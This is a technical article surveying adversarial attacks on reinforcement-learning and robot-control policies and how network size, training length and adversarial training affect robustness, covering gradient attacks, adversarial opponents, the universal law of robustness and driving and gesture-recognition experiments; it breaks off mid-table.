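# Network size and training length as sources of adversarial robustness in learned policies

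## Learned policies, attacks on them and adversarial training

A learned policy is a neural network that maps an agent's observations, such as a camera image or a robot's joint readings, to the agent's next action. Such networks control simulated walking robots, steer cars and play board games, often very well. However, a change to the input too small for a person to notice, or an opponent trained to beat one particular network, can easily make a competent policy fail. Adversarial robustness is the ability to keep performing well under such attacks.

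Engineers who want more robustness can use more computing power to train a larger network or to train longer against attacks. Much of the research on both methods uses image classifiers, networks that assign one label to each picture. It is less clear whether either method works for policies, and whether more of one can replace some of the other.

### Policy, reward and episode

Take a simulated robot called Ant, a four-legged body in the MuJoCo physics simulator that earns points for walking forward. At each time step $t$ the policy receives 111 numbers that describe the robot's state $s_t$, and it returns an action $a_t$, a set of forces on the joints. The simulator computes the next state and a reward $r_t$, a number that measures how well the step served the task. One run from the starting position until the robot falls or time runs out is an episode. In the notation that Schott, Delas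 and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training*, use for their survey of the field, the policy is a function $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$, the probability of action $a$ in state $s$. The symbol $\theta$ stands for the network's weights. The score of an episode is its return,

$$\sum_{t} \gamma^t r_t ,$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

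Reinforcement learning finds good weights by trial and error. The algorithm runs the policy, records what happens, and adjusts $\theta$ so that actions followed by high returns become more probable. The training examples are the states the policy reaches while it learns, not a fixed dataset, and nobody supplies the correct action for them.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, trained an Ant policy in this way for 10 million steps. Its network had two hidden layers of 64 units, or about 11,000 parameters before the output layer. The policy's nominal performance, which is its average score per episode when nobody attacks it, was 5,687 points.

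### Attacks on what the policy observes

An observation attack changes the victim's input, within a fixed limit called the attack budget, to lower its reward. In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017) attacked policies for four Atari games, trained with three different algorithms. They altered the screen images fed to the network but not the game itself. No pixel could change by more than the budget $\epsilon$, measured on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. In many cases $\epsilon = 0.001$ cut the score by half or more. An 8-bit image stores brightness in steps of 1/255, about 0.004, so saving the picture in that format would round away a change that small.

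To find the change they used the fast gradient sign method, which comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. Training needs the gradient of the loss $J$ (the measure of error) with respect to the weights. The attack takes the gradient with respect to the input instead, and moves every input value by the full budget in whichever direction raises the loss:

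$$x' = x + \epsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big).$$

For a classifier, $y$ is the correct label. A policy has no correct label, so Huang and colleagues let $y$ be the action the policy rated highest, and the attack pushes the network away from that action.

Such a small budget is enough because many tiny changes add up. Goodfellow and colleagues show that the attack shifts the output of a linear function with $n$ inputs and weights of average size $m$ by $\epsilon m n$. The Atari policies took in four frames of 84 × 84 pixels, so $n$ = 28,224, and a budget of 0.001 shifts the output as much as changing 28 pixels of average weight from black to white. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out. If the signs are random and the weights equally large, the typical shift is only $\epsilon m \sqrt{n}$, which here is 168 times smaller. Real networks are not linear, and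 the measured gap is narrower. In *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies*, Kos and Song (2017) found adversarial changes an order of magnitude more effective than noise.

A single step is a crude search. The iterated form takes several smaller steps of size $\alpha$ and recomputes the gradient at each one:

$$x^{(i+1)} = \Pi_{\epsilon}\Big(x^{(i)} + \alpha \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x^{(i)}, y)\big)\Big).$$

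The operator $\Pi_\epsilon$ moves any value more than $\epsilon$ from the original input back to the edge of the allowed range. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) credits this refinement to Kurakin and colleagues and describes it as the stronger attack. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) treat it as projected gradient descent (PGD) and restart it from many random points inside the allowed range. Each step requires one forward and one backward pass through the whole network.

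### Opponents as attackers

Often an attacker cannot change a policy's input directly but can influence it by acting in the same environment. Another driver, for example, cannot edit the pixels in a car's camera image but can drive oddly in front of the car. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) froze a victim policy, treated it as part of the environment, and used ordinary reinforcement learning to train an opponent whose only reward was beating it. Such an opponent, called an adversarial policy, needs no access to the victim's weights and makes only legal moves.

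The clearest case is a game between two simulated humanoid robots, in which a runner tries to cross a line and a blocker tries to stop it. A normal blocker won 47% of games. The adversarial blocker won 86% by lying on the ground in contorted poses, which made the runner fall over without being touched. When the experimenters replaced the runner's observation of its opponent with a constant, the runner beat the same adversary in 99% of games, so the poses must have worked through what the runner observed. Opponents that moved at random or lay limp won less than 1% of games, so strange behavior alone does not explain the adversary's success. The adversary trained for 20 million time steps, and the runner for at least 680 million.

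### Training against attacks

The standard defence, adversarial training, puts the attack inside the training loop. Mądry and colleagues wrote it as a min-max problem over a data distribution $\mathcal{D}$ of inputs $x$ and labels $y$:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}} \Big[ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} J(\theta, x+\delta, y) \Big].$$

The inner maximum is the attack, which looks for the worst change $\delta$ that keeps every input value within $\epsilon$ of the original. The outer minimum trains the network on the altered inputs. In practice, the algorithm takes a batch of examples, runs PGD against the current weights, updates the weights on the altered batch and repeats. It has to run the attack again each time because the earlier adversarial examples were computed against the old weights.

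PGD only approximates the inner maximum, so it could miss much worse inputs. Mądry and colleagues restarted it 100,000 times on single images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. This is decent evidence that gradient attacks on a classifier come close to the worst inputs that gradients can find. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) still uses the adversarial training objective unchanged.

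A walking robot needs a different objective, because the altered input at one step decides where the robot is at the next. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, supplied the formal setting. An attacker $\nu$ replaces the true state $s$ with a false one, $\nu(s)$, from an allowed set $B(s)$. The policy acts on the false state and the simulator moves on from the true one. Training then means solving

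$$\max_\theta \; \min_{\nu} \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big], \qquad a_t \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid \nu(s_t)), \quad \nu(s_t) \in B(s_t).$$

For a fixed policy, the value of a state under the strongest attacker obeys

$$V(s) = \min_{\hat{s} \in B(s)} \sum_a \pi(a \mid \hat{s}) \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s, a)\,\big[R(s,a,s') + \gamma V(s')\big],$$

where $p$ gives the probability of each next state $s'$ and $R$ the reward for getting there. $V$ stands on both sides. The best false observation now depends on all the damage that later ones can do, so the attacker may accept a harmless-looking step that leaves Ant leaning, and topple it several steps on. A misread photograph has no such consequences for the next photograph.

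The compounding can be severe. Zhang and colleagues proved that the attacker can lower the value of a state by at most

$$2\Big[1 + \frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\Big] \max |R|$$

times the largest shift it can cause in the policy's action probabilities. With $\gamma = 0.99$ the factor is 19,802 times the largest single reward. No return can exceed 100 times that reward, so the guarantee is empty unless the shift stays below about one percent. This is a loose worst-case bound, and real losses may be far smaller. It did motivate a practical defence, a penalty during training on how much the action changes when the observation moves within its budget.

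Policies also present obstacles that don't arise with a fixed dataset. A best policy may not exist, since protecting one state can mean giving up value in another. Some of the weakness also comes from outside the network. In their 2021 paper, Zhang and colleagues computed an exactly optimal policy for a small grid world and stored it in a table rather than a network. An attacker that shifted the reported position by a single cell repeatedly sent the agent into a trap. A table has no approximation error, so extra parameters could not have made that policy more robust. A policy that took past observations into account nearly eliminated the damage.

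Zhang and colleagues reported in 2020 that directly applying the classifier method of adding attacked observations to the training data tended to make training unstable or to help little against strong attacks. Their later method alternates repeatedly between training a neural network attacker to minimise the reward while the policy is held fixed, and training the policy while the attacker is held fixed.

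### What an attacked sample costs

Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations spent, splits into three factors:

$$C = M \times D \times (1 + k).$$

$M$ is the compute needed to pass one sample forward and backward through the network, which grows with the parameter count. $D$ is the number of samples, counting a sample again each time the algorithm updates the weights on it. $k$ is the number of extra passes per sample used to find an attack.

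Suppose one pass takes a million operations and training uses 10 million samples. Ordinary training then takes $10^{13}$ operations. Adversarial training with a ten-step attack ($k = 10$) needs eleven passes per sample, or $1.1 \times 10^{14}$ operations in total. The same amount of compute would allow ordinary training on 110 million samples, or on the original 10 million with a network that needs eleven times as many operations per pass.

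Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Training for Free!*, estimate that training against a $k$-step attack takes $1 + k$ times as much computation as ordinary training. *Exploring Model Robustness with Adaptive Networks and Improved Adversarial Training* (2020) gives the same factor, while *Fast is better than free* (2020) counts only the attack steps and gives $k$. Measured increases in training time fall between the two estimates or slightly below them. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, Shafahi and colleagues report 780 minutes for ordinary training and 5,418 for training against a seven-step attack, a ratio of 6.9, compared with estimates of 8 and 7.

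Their own method is the main exception to the formula. It gets the gradients for the weights and the attack from the same backward pass, so $k$ is effectively zero. They replayed every batch several times in a row to let the attack build up. With eight replays, the method goes through the dataset an eighth as many times, which keeps the total number of updates constant. Training then took 785 minutes, and the network classified 46.8% of images correctly under a 20-step attack, against 45.8% for the slower version.

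For policies, the formula must also include the simulator, which has to run for every new sample. If the attacker is a learned network, $k$ is its total training compute divided by $M \times D$. In the alternating method above, the attacker has the same architecture as the policy and gets one round of updates for each round the policy gets, so $k$ is roughly 1.

### Four meanings of "trained longer"

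| What increases | Effect on compute | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Samples | $D$ rises, and the simulator runs longer | 10 million steps for the Ant policy of Zhang and colleagues |
| Updates per sample | $D$ rises with no new simulation | Gleave and colleagues went over each batch of experience four times |
| Strength of the attack | $k$ rises | seven attack steps in place of two, in Shafahi and colleagues |
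| Rounds of attack and defence | $D$ and the attacker's compute both rise | a victim retrained against one adversary, then against its successor |

Experiments lengthen training in different ways. On CIFAR-100, a harder set of photographs, Shafahi and colleagues trained one network against two-step attacks and another against seven-step attacks. The second took 2.5 times as much wall-clock time to train. It was more accurate under attack than the first (22.8% versus 17.1%) but less accurate on clean images (59.9% versus 67.9%). This experiment lengthened training by raising $k$, the number of attack steps, so it doesn't show what more samples would have done. Extra updates on old samples also lengthen training, but they give the policy no states it hasn't already visited.

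### Reading a robustness figure

Robust performance is the reward or accuracy that remains under attack, and it depends heavily on which attack is used. Zhang and colleagues ran six attacks, each with a budget of 0.15, on the Ant policy described above and on a second policy trained with the penalty on changed actions. The figures are average rewards over 50 episodes.

| Attack | Ordinary policy | Policy with penalty |
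|---|---|---|
| None | 5,687 | 4,292 |
| Random noise | 5,261 | 4,986 |
| Gradient of a value estimate | 4,934 | 4,805 |
| Attack computed on an imitation of the policy | 3,668 | 4,079 |
| Largest change of action | 1,759 | 4,662 |
| Gradient of a specially trained value estimate | 268 | 3,412 |
| Attacker trained by reinforcement learning | −872 | 2,511 |

With noise alone, the ordinary policy appears robust and the penalty appears to add nothing, since the gap between 5,261 and 4,986 is well inside the spread between episodes. Under the learned attacker, the ordinary policy walks backwards, while the policy trained with the penalty keeps more than half its reward. The attack budget matters as much as the type of attack. The same paper allowed 0.15 for Ant and 0.05 for a two-legged walker, so comparing their scores directly would mean little.

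Measured robustness also depends on how much effort goes into the attack. For each policy, the experimenters trained between 100 and 200 attackers with different settings and reported the one that did the most harm. Training a single attacker would probably have produced a higher and less accurate robustness figure. *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning* (Lechner, Amini and colleagues, 2022) points out that proving no successful attack exists is infeasible for networks of ordinary size, because the problem is NP-hard even for one input. Any measured robustness is therefore an upper bound, which further attacks can lower but not raise.

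The attack used to test a defence should also be designed after the defence. A weak evaluation reuses an attack the defence was trained against, or uses one too simple to find the remaining weaknesses. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a digit classifier on single-step attacks, which cut its error under such attacks from 89.4% to 17.9%, but later work found that this training gives no protection against iterated attacks. An adaptive attack is one that the attacker builds or trains anew against the defended policy. Gleave and colleagues tested their runner this way. After they retrained it, it lost to the original adversary only about 10% of the time, down from 87%. They then trained a new adversary against the retrained runner, and it won at least as often as the first had before the retraining. The new adversary had switched to tripping the runner up, which Gleave and colleagues took as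 a sign that the original method no longer worked.

### The question in exact form

At equal robust performance, how much training does a larger network save? To make this measurable, fix the attack, its budget and the attacker's effort, and choose a level of robust performance $P$. Let $D_P(N)$ be the smallest number of samples with which a network of $N$ parameters reaches $P$. A network of size $N_2 > N_1$ saves samples if $D_P(N_2) < D_P(N_1)$. With the same $k$ for both, it saves compute only if

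$$M(N_2)\, D_P(N_2) < M(N_1)\, D_P(N_1),$$

so a network that costs twice as much per pass has to get there on fewer than half the samples. How best to divide a fixed budget depends on how quickly $D_P$ falls as $N$ grows. It is also possible that the smaller network never reaches $P$, however long it trains, and in that case no amount of training can substitute for size.

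## Why a robust network may need more parameters

The best-developed argument that a network can be too small to become robust comes from the theory of fitting data. A function that memorizes noisy examples and stays smooth between them needs far more parameters than one that only memorizes them. The proofs concern fixed datasets, and only part of the argument carries over to policies.

### Slope as a measure of robustness

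The Lipschitz constant of a function $f$ is the smallest number $L$ for which

$$|f(x) - f(x')| \le L\,\|x - x'\|$$

holds for every pair of inputs, where $\|\cdot\|$ is ordinary straight-line distance. It is the steepest slope of the function anywhere.

A robot's network might turn 541 laser distance readings into one steering value between −1 and 1. An attacker who can change each reading by up to 0.01 can move the input by a Euclidean distance of at most 0.01 × √541 = 0.23. If the network's Lipschitz constant $L$ is 1, the steering value changes by at most 0.23. If $L = 23$, the bound is 5.3, which guarantees nothing because the steering value can't change by more than 2 anyway.

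A small $L$ therefore guarantees stability, but a large $L$ doesn't prove that the network is vulnerable, since its output may change steeply only where no real inputs fall. Smoothness alone isn't useful either, because a network that always gives the same answer has $L = 0$. The relevant quantity is the smallest $L$ possible for a network that also fits its data.

### The universal law of robustness

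*A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (Bubeck and Sellke, 2021) proves a lower bound on $L$. Let $n$ be the number of distinct training examples, $d$ the number of values in each input, and $p$ the number of parameters. A second pass over the same data does not increase $n$. The law has four premises.

1. The weights have bounded size, and a small change in the weights makes only a small change in the function. Without a limit on the weights, the law fails for networks of three layers.
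2. The inputs are independent draws from a distribution that satisfies isoperimetry. This means that any function with a small Lipschitz constant takes nearly the same value on nearly all inputs. High-dimensional Gaussians, spheres and cubes have this property, and the law also allows mixtures of such distributions.
3. The labels are noisy. Even the best possible prediction of the label from the input leaves an average squared error of $\sigma^2 > 0$.
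4. The network's error on the training data is at most $\sigma^2 - \eta$, which is below the noise level. It can only get there by memorizing some of the noise.

With high probability over the draw of the data, every function that meets these conditions satisfies

$$L \;\gtrsim\; \frac{\eta}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}},$$

where the symbol $\gtrsim$ leaves out constants and logarithmic factors. With $p \approx n$ parameters, which is about what it takes to fit $n$ examples at all, the slope is at least of order $\sqrt{d}$. To bring it down to a constant, the network needs $p \approx nd$.

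This rate is close to the best possible. Bubeck and Sellke construct a function that has a smooth bump at each training input, with height equal to that input's label. Random points in high dimensions lie far apart, so the bumps do not overlap. Each bump needs $d + 1$ parameters to store the input and its label, so the whole function needs $n(d+1)$. The function is smooth and fits the training data, but it does not generalize because it returns zero for almost any new input.

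### Why the bound holds

The idea of the proof is easiest to see with labels that are coin flips between +1 and −1. Fix one function $f$ with Lipschitz constant $L$ before drawing any data. Isoperimetry gives

$$\Pr\big[\,|f(x) - \mathbb{E}f| \ge t\,\big] \le 2\exp\!\Big(-\frac{d\,t^2}{2cL^2}\Big),$$

where $c$ is a constant of the distribution. The average $\mathbb{E}f$ cannot be close to both +1 and −1, so $f$ outputs at least one of the two labels only rarely, with probability at most about $\exp(-d/L^2)$. Roughly half the examples carry that label. The chance that $f$ fits all $n$ examples is then at most about $\exp(-nd/L^2)$.

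A network can represent many functions, and one of them might fit the data by luck. If it can represent $K$ functions, the chance that any of them fits is at most $K\exp(-nd/L^2)$. For a network with $p$ parameters of limited precision, $\log K \approx p$, up to logarithmic factors. A fit is therefore very unlikely unless $p \ge nd/L^2$, which rearranges to the law.

The proof covers every setting of the weights, including those that no training run would reach, so longer training cannot get around the bound while the premises hold. Neither can distillation, which trains a small network to imitate a large one. Early stopping can avoid the bound because it halts training before the error falls below the noise level, so the fourth premise does not hold. Bubeck and Sellke cite experiments in which early stopping improved robustness.

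### A lower bound without noise

Gao, Cai and colleagues (2019) had reached the same product $nd$ with a different argument in *Convergence of Adversarial Training in Overparametrized Neural Networks*. They measured capacity by the VC dimension, the largest number of points that a family of functions can label in every possible combination. If a family contains, for any $n$ well-separated points and any labels of ±1, a function that is correct at each point and everywhere within a fixed distance of it, then the family's VC dimension is at least of order $nd$. If the function has to be correct only at the points themselves, a four-layer network with a number of parameters proportional to $n$ is enough, and its VC dimension is at most of order $n \log n$.

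This result doesn't assume noise or isoperimetry. However, it requires robustness on every possible dataset and labelling, while an engineer needs it on only one. It also sets a minimum VC dimension rather than a minimum parameter count. A network's VC dimension grows roughly with its depth times its parameter count, so a deeper network could reach the minimum with fewer parameters.

### The calculation for a robot

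Suppose the laser-guided robot learned from 2,705 scans. Then

$$nd = 2{,}705 \times 541 = 1{,}463{,}405.$$

By this rule of thumb, a network needs about 2,705 parameters to fit noisy steering labels at all and about 1.46 million to fit them smoothly. The expression $\sqrt{nd/p}$ is 23.3 for a network with 2,705 parameters, 3.8 for one with 100,000 and 1 for one with 1.46 million. Lechner and colleagues cite the rule as a reason to try larger networks on robots, and navigation is one of their three tasks.

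The figure of 1.46 million is a rough guide rather than a threshold. Peter (2026), in *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness*, gives a version of the law with explicit constants, which requires at least $4{,}096\,\ln(16/q)/\eta^2$ samples, where $q$ is the accepted probability that the bound fails. With $q$ = 5% and $\eta$ at its largest possible value of 1, that is about 23,600 scans, almost nine times as many as the robot had. Peter did not try to make the constants small, so the true requirement may be much lower, but the theorem as proved doesn't cover this robot.

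The choice of $d$ matters even more. Neighbouring laser beams usually hit the same wall, so the 541 readings do not vary independently. If the scans varied in only ten independent ways, the product would fall to about 27,000. Bubeck and Sellke hope that the law holds for this smaller "effective dimension", and they prove it for data on certain curved surfaces.

Bubeck and Sellke also compare the law with robust training results from Mądry and colleagues on 60,000 images of handwritten digits. Accuracy under attack jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at about 3 million. Each image has 784 pixels, so multiplying the number of images $n$ by the dimension $d$ gives 47 million. Using an effective dimension between 15 and 150 instead gives roughly 1 to 10 million, which is much closer to the observed parameter counts. But a tenfold range for $d$ makes an approximate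 match fairly easy to get, and Bubeck and Sellke call the comparison highly speculative. The experiments also measured accuracy on new images with a limit on the change to each pixel, while the law concerns training error and straight-line distance.

The same uncertainty applies to camera images. The largest driving network of Lechner and colleagues has 7.7 million parameters and takes in 160 × 48 color images, or 23,040 values each. If every value counts as a dimension, the network is large enough for only 334 images. If the effective dimension is 40, which is one published estimate for ImageNet photographs, the network is large enough for about 190,000.

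### From fixed datasets to policies

The driving network learned by imitating recordings of a human driver. Imitation learning of this kind fits the premises fairly well because the dataset is fixed and human steering is noisy, but reinforcement learning fits them badly.

One difference is that the agent keeps collecting new states, so $n$ has no fixed value. If every training step of the Ant policy counts as an example, $nd$ is 10 million × 111, or 1.1 billion, which is about 100,000 times the policy's 11,000 parameters. The policy did collapse under a learned attacker, but this does not confirm the law, because the policy had no noisy labels to fit and the fourth premise therefore has no clear meaning for it.

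The closest thing to a noisy label in reinforcement learning is the return, which many algorithms train a second network to predict. Even here the law has little relevance, because a small network trained on millions of fresh samples can hardly memorize noise. Peter proves that fitting $n$ samples below the noise level by a margin $\eta$ takes at least about $n\eta^2$ parameters, leaving out constants and logarithms. With 10 million samples, a network with 11,000 parameters could therefore reach a margin of only about 0.03.

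Where the premises do hold, longer training would complement a larger network but could not replace missing parameters. Training on more fresh examples raises $n$, so a network whose training error is still below the noise needs more parameters to stay smooth. Extra passes over old examples leave $n$ unchanged but tend to push the training error further below the noise, which raises $\eta$. Both changes raise the lower bound on the slope.

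Many controllers also observe only a few numbers. A cart that balances a pole, a standard test task, has four inputs, so $nd$ is only four times $n$. In so few dimensions, crowding among the data points becomes the larger problem. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) drops the second premise and gives a lower bound on the slope of order $n^{1/d}$ for any data in a bounded region, however many parameters the network has. The bound arises because $n$ points in such a region cannot all be far apart. Some pairs lie within about $n^{-1/d}$ of each other, and fitting different labels at the two points requires a steep slope. With 10 million samples, $n^{1/d}$ is 56 for the cart and 1.2 for Ant. If a network for the cart memorized the noise in that many samples, extra parameters could not make it smooth.

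Dropping isoperimetry also weakens the argument about network size. According to Peter, the corresponding bound for networks of limited size is then of order $\sqrt{n/p}$, without the factor $d$. The case for $nd$ parameters instead of $n$ therefore depends on isoperimetry, which remains an assumption for a robot's observations.

### Theory from 2025 and 2026

Peter's extension to dependent data is the closest of the recent results to reinforcement learning. It covers Markov chains, sequences in which each state depends only on the one before, and Peter gives reinforcement-learning trajectories as an example. The lower bound keeps its rate, $\sqrt{nd/p}$. The chain must be stationary (the distribution of states does not change over time), and its dependence on past states must fade quickly enough. The labels must also be independent of one another given the states. A policy that is still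 learning is not stationary, because it visits different states as its behavior changes.

The theorem also limits the size of the network. It requires

$$n \ge \frac{2{,}709\,Q}{\eta\sqrt{g}},$$

where $g$, between 0 and 1, measures how fast the chain forgets, and $Q$ is at least 3.9 times the parameter count. Even with $\eta = g = 1$, this allows fewer than one parameter per 10,000 samples, or about 950 for Ant's 10 million steps. Better constants would raise the ceiling, but it would still grow with $n$ and not with $nd$. The theorem thus shows that very small networks must be steep if they fit noise. It does not establish that a network trained on a trajectory needs $nd$ parameters.

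Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj first conjectured the law for two-layer networks with Gaussian data and weights of any size. Peter reports that Shmalo proved this conjecture in July 2026, up to one logarithmic factor, for piecewise-linear activation functions. According to *Does Order Matter* (2026), Das and colleagues extended the law from squared error to a broad family of losses, including common classification losses.

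The number of parameters needed for a given level of robustness may be different for classifiers. Peter cites a 2026 result by von Berg and colleagues on the average distance from an input to the decision boundary, the surface where the predicted label changes. For a classifier that fits all $n$ examples, chosen from a finite family whose size has logarithm $p \ge n$, that distance is at most of order $p/(n\sqrt{d})$. Keeping it constant therefore requires $p$ of order $n\sqrt{d}$. If the laser-guided robot's steering were a choice between two directions, the requirement would be about 63,000 instead of 1.46 million. The two results measure different things, an average distance and a worst slope, and would lead a designer to choose very different network sizes.

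Zhang, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Bigger Is Safer*, study a different threat, and their result does not cover changed observations or controllers. Their model is a single layer of linear attention, a simplified part of a language model, which solves regression problems from examples in its prompt. The attacker shifts the distribution of problems by a distance $\rho$, and the model's size is the dimension $m$ of its attention heads. The bound on the added error contains a term proportional to $\rho\sqrt{d/m}$, from which they conclude that the tolerable shift grows as $\sqrt{m}$. On synthetic problems with $m$ from 4 to 1,024, they measured an exponent of 0.453, close to one half. But the bound also has a term proportional to $\rho^2$ that does not shrink as $m$ grows, so the shift that the bound guarantees must eventually stop growing unless the prompt also contains more examples.

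### Why a larger network can still be steep

The universal law gives a necessary condition. A network with $nd$ parameters can be smooth, but the law doesn't guarantee it. Peter cites work by Bombari and colleagues in which random features models remain non-robust at any size, while another kind of model reaches the law's rate once its parameter count $p$ is around $nd$.

In the other direction, Gao and colleagues prove that adversarial training of a wide enough network brings the training loss under the chosen attack close to the best achievable robust loss. The width their proof requires for deep networks grows as the inverse seventh power of the remaining gap, so halving the gap multiplies the required width by 128. The guarantee also covers only the training examples and the attack used in training. Gao and colleagues note that in experiments, extra capacity helps much less on new examples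 than on the training data.

Extra width can even make predictions less stable. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?*, trained image classifiers on an objective with two parts:

$$\text{loss on clean images} \;+\; \lambda \times \text{increase in loss under attack}.$$

The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the second part counts. An image counts toward robust accuracy only if the network classifies it correctly and no allowed change alters the prediction. Wu and colleagues use "perturbation stability" to mean the share of images whose prediction no allowed change alters, whether or not that prediction is correct.

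They varied the width of a 34-layer network on CIFAR-10. The widest version has ten times as many channels per layer as the narrowest, and so roughly a hundred times as many parameters. The table gives their results for TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that measures the second part by how much the predictions change.

| | Width 1 | Width 5 | Width 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy at λ = 6 | 76.3% | 84.4% | 84.9% |
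| Perturbation stability at λ = 6 | 69.3% | 68.3% | 67.3% |
| Robust accuracy at λ = 6 | 47.8% | 54.5% | 54.2% |
| Best λ tested | 9 | 12 | 18 |
| Robust accuracy at best λ | 48.0% | 55.6% | 56.4% |

At equal $\lambda$, stability falls as the network gets wider. Robust accuracy still rises by more than six points from the narrowest network to the widest, because the gain in clean accuracy is much larger than the loss of stability. Robust accuracy drops by 0.3 points from width 5 to width 10, which is within the spread between repeated runs. With ordinary adversarial training at $\lambda = 1.25$, the drop exceeds the spread, from 53.1% at width 5 to 52.0% at width 10. At $\lambda = 2$, the widest network is ahead again, with 55.8% against 54.1%.

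Wu and colleagues also offer a theoretical explanation. For networks whose weights stay close to their starting values, they prove that the slope of the loss with respect to the input is at most of order $\sqrt{\text{width} \times \text{depth}}$. They conclude from this that wider networks are more vulnerable, but an upper bound that grows with width doesn't show that the slope itself grows. Their measurements are better evidence, because the largest slopes found along the attack during adversarial training were generally higher in wider networks.

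The universal law limits how smooth a network of a given size can be while it fits noise. Wu and colleagues' results are consistent with it, because they measured how smooth particular networks became after a particular kind of training. Their remedy is to raise $\lambda$ along with the width. Testing six values on the widest network took 192 GPU-hours, so they also devised a method that needs less compute, called Width Adjusted Regularization. It first tunes $\lambda$ on a narrow network and records the ratio between the two parts of the loss. While the wide network trains, it raises $\lambda$ whenever the loss from attacks becomes too large relative to that ratio. This took 50 GPU-hours including the tuning and reached a robust accuracy of 56.5%, matching the manual search.

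The same problem could arise with policies. The penalty on changed actions that Zhang and colleagues used for Ant also has a weight. Someone who tunes that weight on a small policy and reuses it on a large one may underestimate what the larger network can do.

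## What larger networks do for controllers under attack

Lechner, Hasani and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Training is Not Ready for Robot Learning*, found that robots performed worse with adversarially trained networks than with ordinary ones, and that the added robustness did not make up for the loss. This may have been because the networks were too small to be both accurate and robust. In 2022, Lechner and colleagues tested larger networks and four other proposed remedies by training 456 networks on three robot tasks. All three tasks use supervised learning, so the results concern controllers that learn from labelled examples rather than from reward.

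### Driving

The driving network receives an image from a camera on top of the car and predicts the curvature of the road ahead. After training on a human driver's recordings, it steered a car in a simulator called VISTA. The comparison included two convolutional networks, which slide small filters across the image, with 440,000 and 7.7 million parameters. It also included a 2.0-million-parameter vision transformer, which cuts the image into patches and computes how much each patch should influence the others.

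Lechner and colleagues trained every network for 900,000 steps of 64 images each. They repeated the training without attacks and with each attack budget from 1 to 8, on a brightness scale from 0 to 255. Each trained network then drove 100 times each in summer, winter, autumn and night conditions. The training recordings came only from summer and winter. A run counted as a crash if the car left the road.

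After adversarial training with large budgets, the two larger networks crashed less often in summer and winter than the smallest one, but none of them drove safely. Most of the ordinarily trained networks completed all 200 summer and winter runs without a crash. In autumn and at night, adversarial training hurt every network. Ordinary training gave the best driving across the four conditions.

No attacker altered the camera image during these drives. The budgets applied only to training, so the crash counts measure nominal performance and show how much adversarial training reduced driving skill. The larger networks lost less skill, but these drives did not test whether they also crash less under attack.

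The networks differ in design as well as size. The largest has a fifth convolutional layer and uses batch normalization, which rescales the signals between layers. The 2.0-million-parameter network has a different architecture altogether.

Training both networks for the same number of steps also gave the large one more compute. By a rough count from the published layer sizes, the small convolutional network uses 110 to 180 million multiplications per image and the large one 1.1 to 3.2 billion, depending on how the layers treat the edges of the image. The small network could have trained for about 9 to 16 million steps with the compute used for the large one. Lechner and colleagues did not try this, so extra training might have helped as much as the extra parameters did.

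The transformer kept more driving skill than the small convolutional network while using less compute per image. It has more than four times as many parameters but needs only about 80 million multiplications per image, because it applies its weights to just 40 patches.

Another remedy, a smoother activation function, improved robustness in earlier work on image classifiers at about the same accuracy, but the driving network that used it crashed more in the simulator.

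### Gesture recognition

The second task does include an attacker. A classifier uses a picture to choose one of three operating modes for a mobile robot: idle, enable or disable. The dataset has only 2,029 pictures, with a tenth set aside for validation, so every network started from weights pretrained on other images.

Lechner and colleagues measured robust accuracy on the validation pictures under an iterated gradient attack with a budget of 8. To measure clean accuracy, they collected 459 new pictures that resemble what the robot would see in use. They compared three ResNets, which are convolutional networks, with three vision transformers (ViTs).

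Some of the networks also trained with adversarial weight perturbation, a method that Wu, Xia and Wang introduced in 2020. It adds a second attack, aimed at the weights:

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{v} \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} J(\theta + v,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big].$$

The shift $v$ can change each layer's weights only by a small fraction of their size. At each step, the algorithm attacks the images, shifts the weights by $v$ to raise the loss, computes the gradient at the shifted weights and applies the update to the original weights. Training then favors weights that keep the loss low when shifted slightly, and networks with such weights tend to stay robust on new examples.

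Each cell in the table gives robust accuracy and then clean accuracy, in percent, averaged over five runs. "WP" stands for weight perturbation.

| Network | Parameters | Ordinary training | Budget 2 | Budget 4 | Budget 4, WP | Budget 8, WP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 24 million | 2.3 / 93.5 | 55.3 / 76.0 | 77.0 / 68.6 | 75.0 / 67.7 | 47.6 / 41.4 |
| ResNet101 | 43 million | 3.8 / 85.9 | 54.8 / 76.1 | 44.4 / 41.5 | 43.8 / 41.7 | 44.2 / 41.7 |
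| ResNet152 | 58 million | 4.4 / 87.2 | 66.7 / 75.8 | 52.6 / 50.8 | 78.0 / 67.3 | 44.2 / 41.7 |
| ViT-Small | 22 million | 0.8 / 94.1 | 48.0 / 83.3 | 72.3 / 75.2 | 58.3 / 85.5 | 61.4 / 66.6 |
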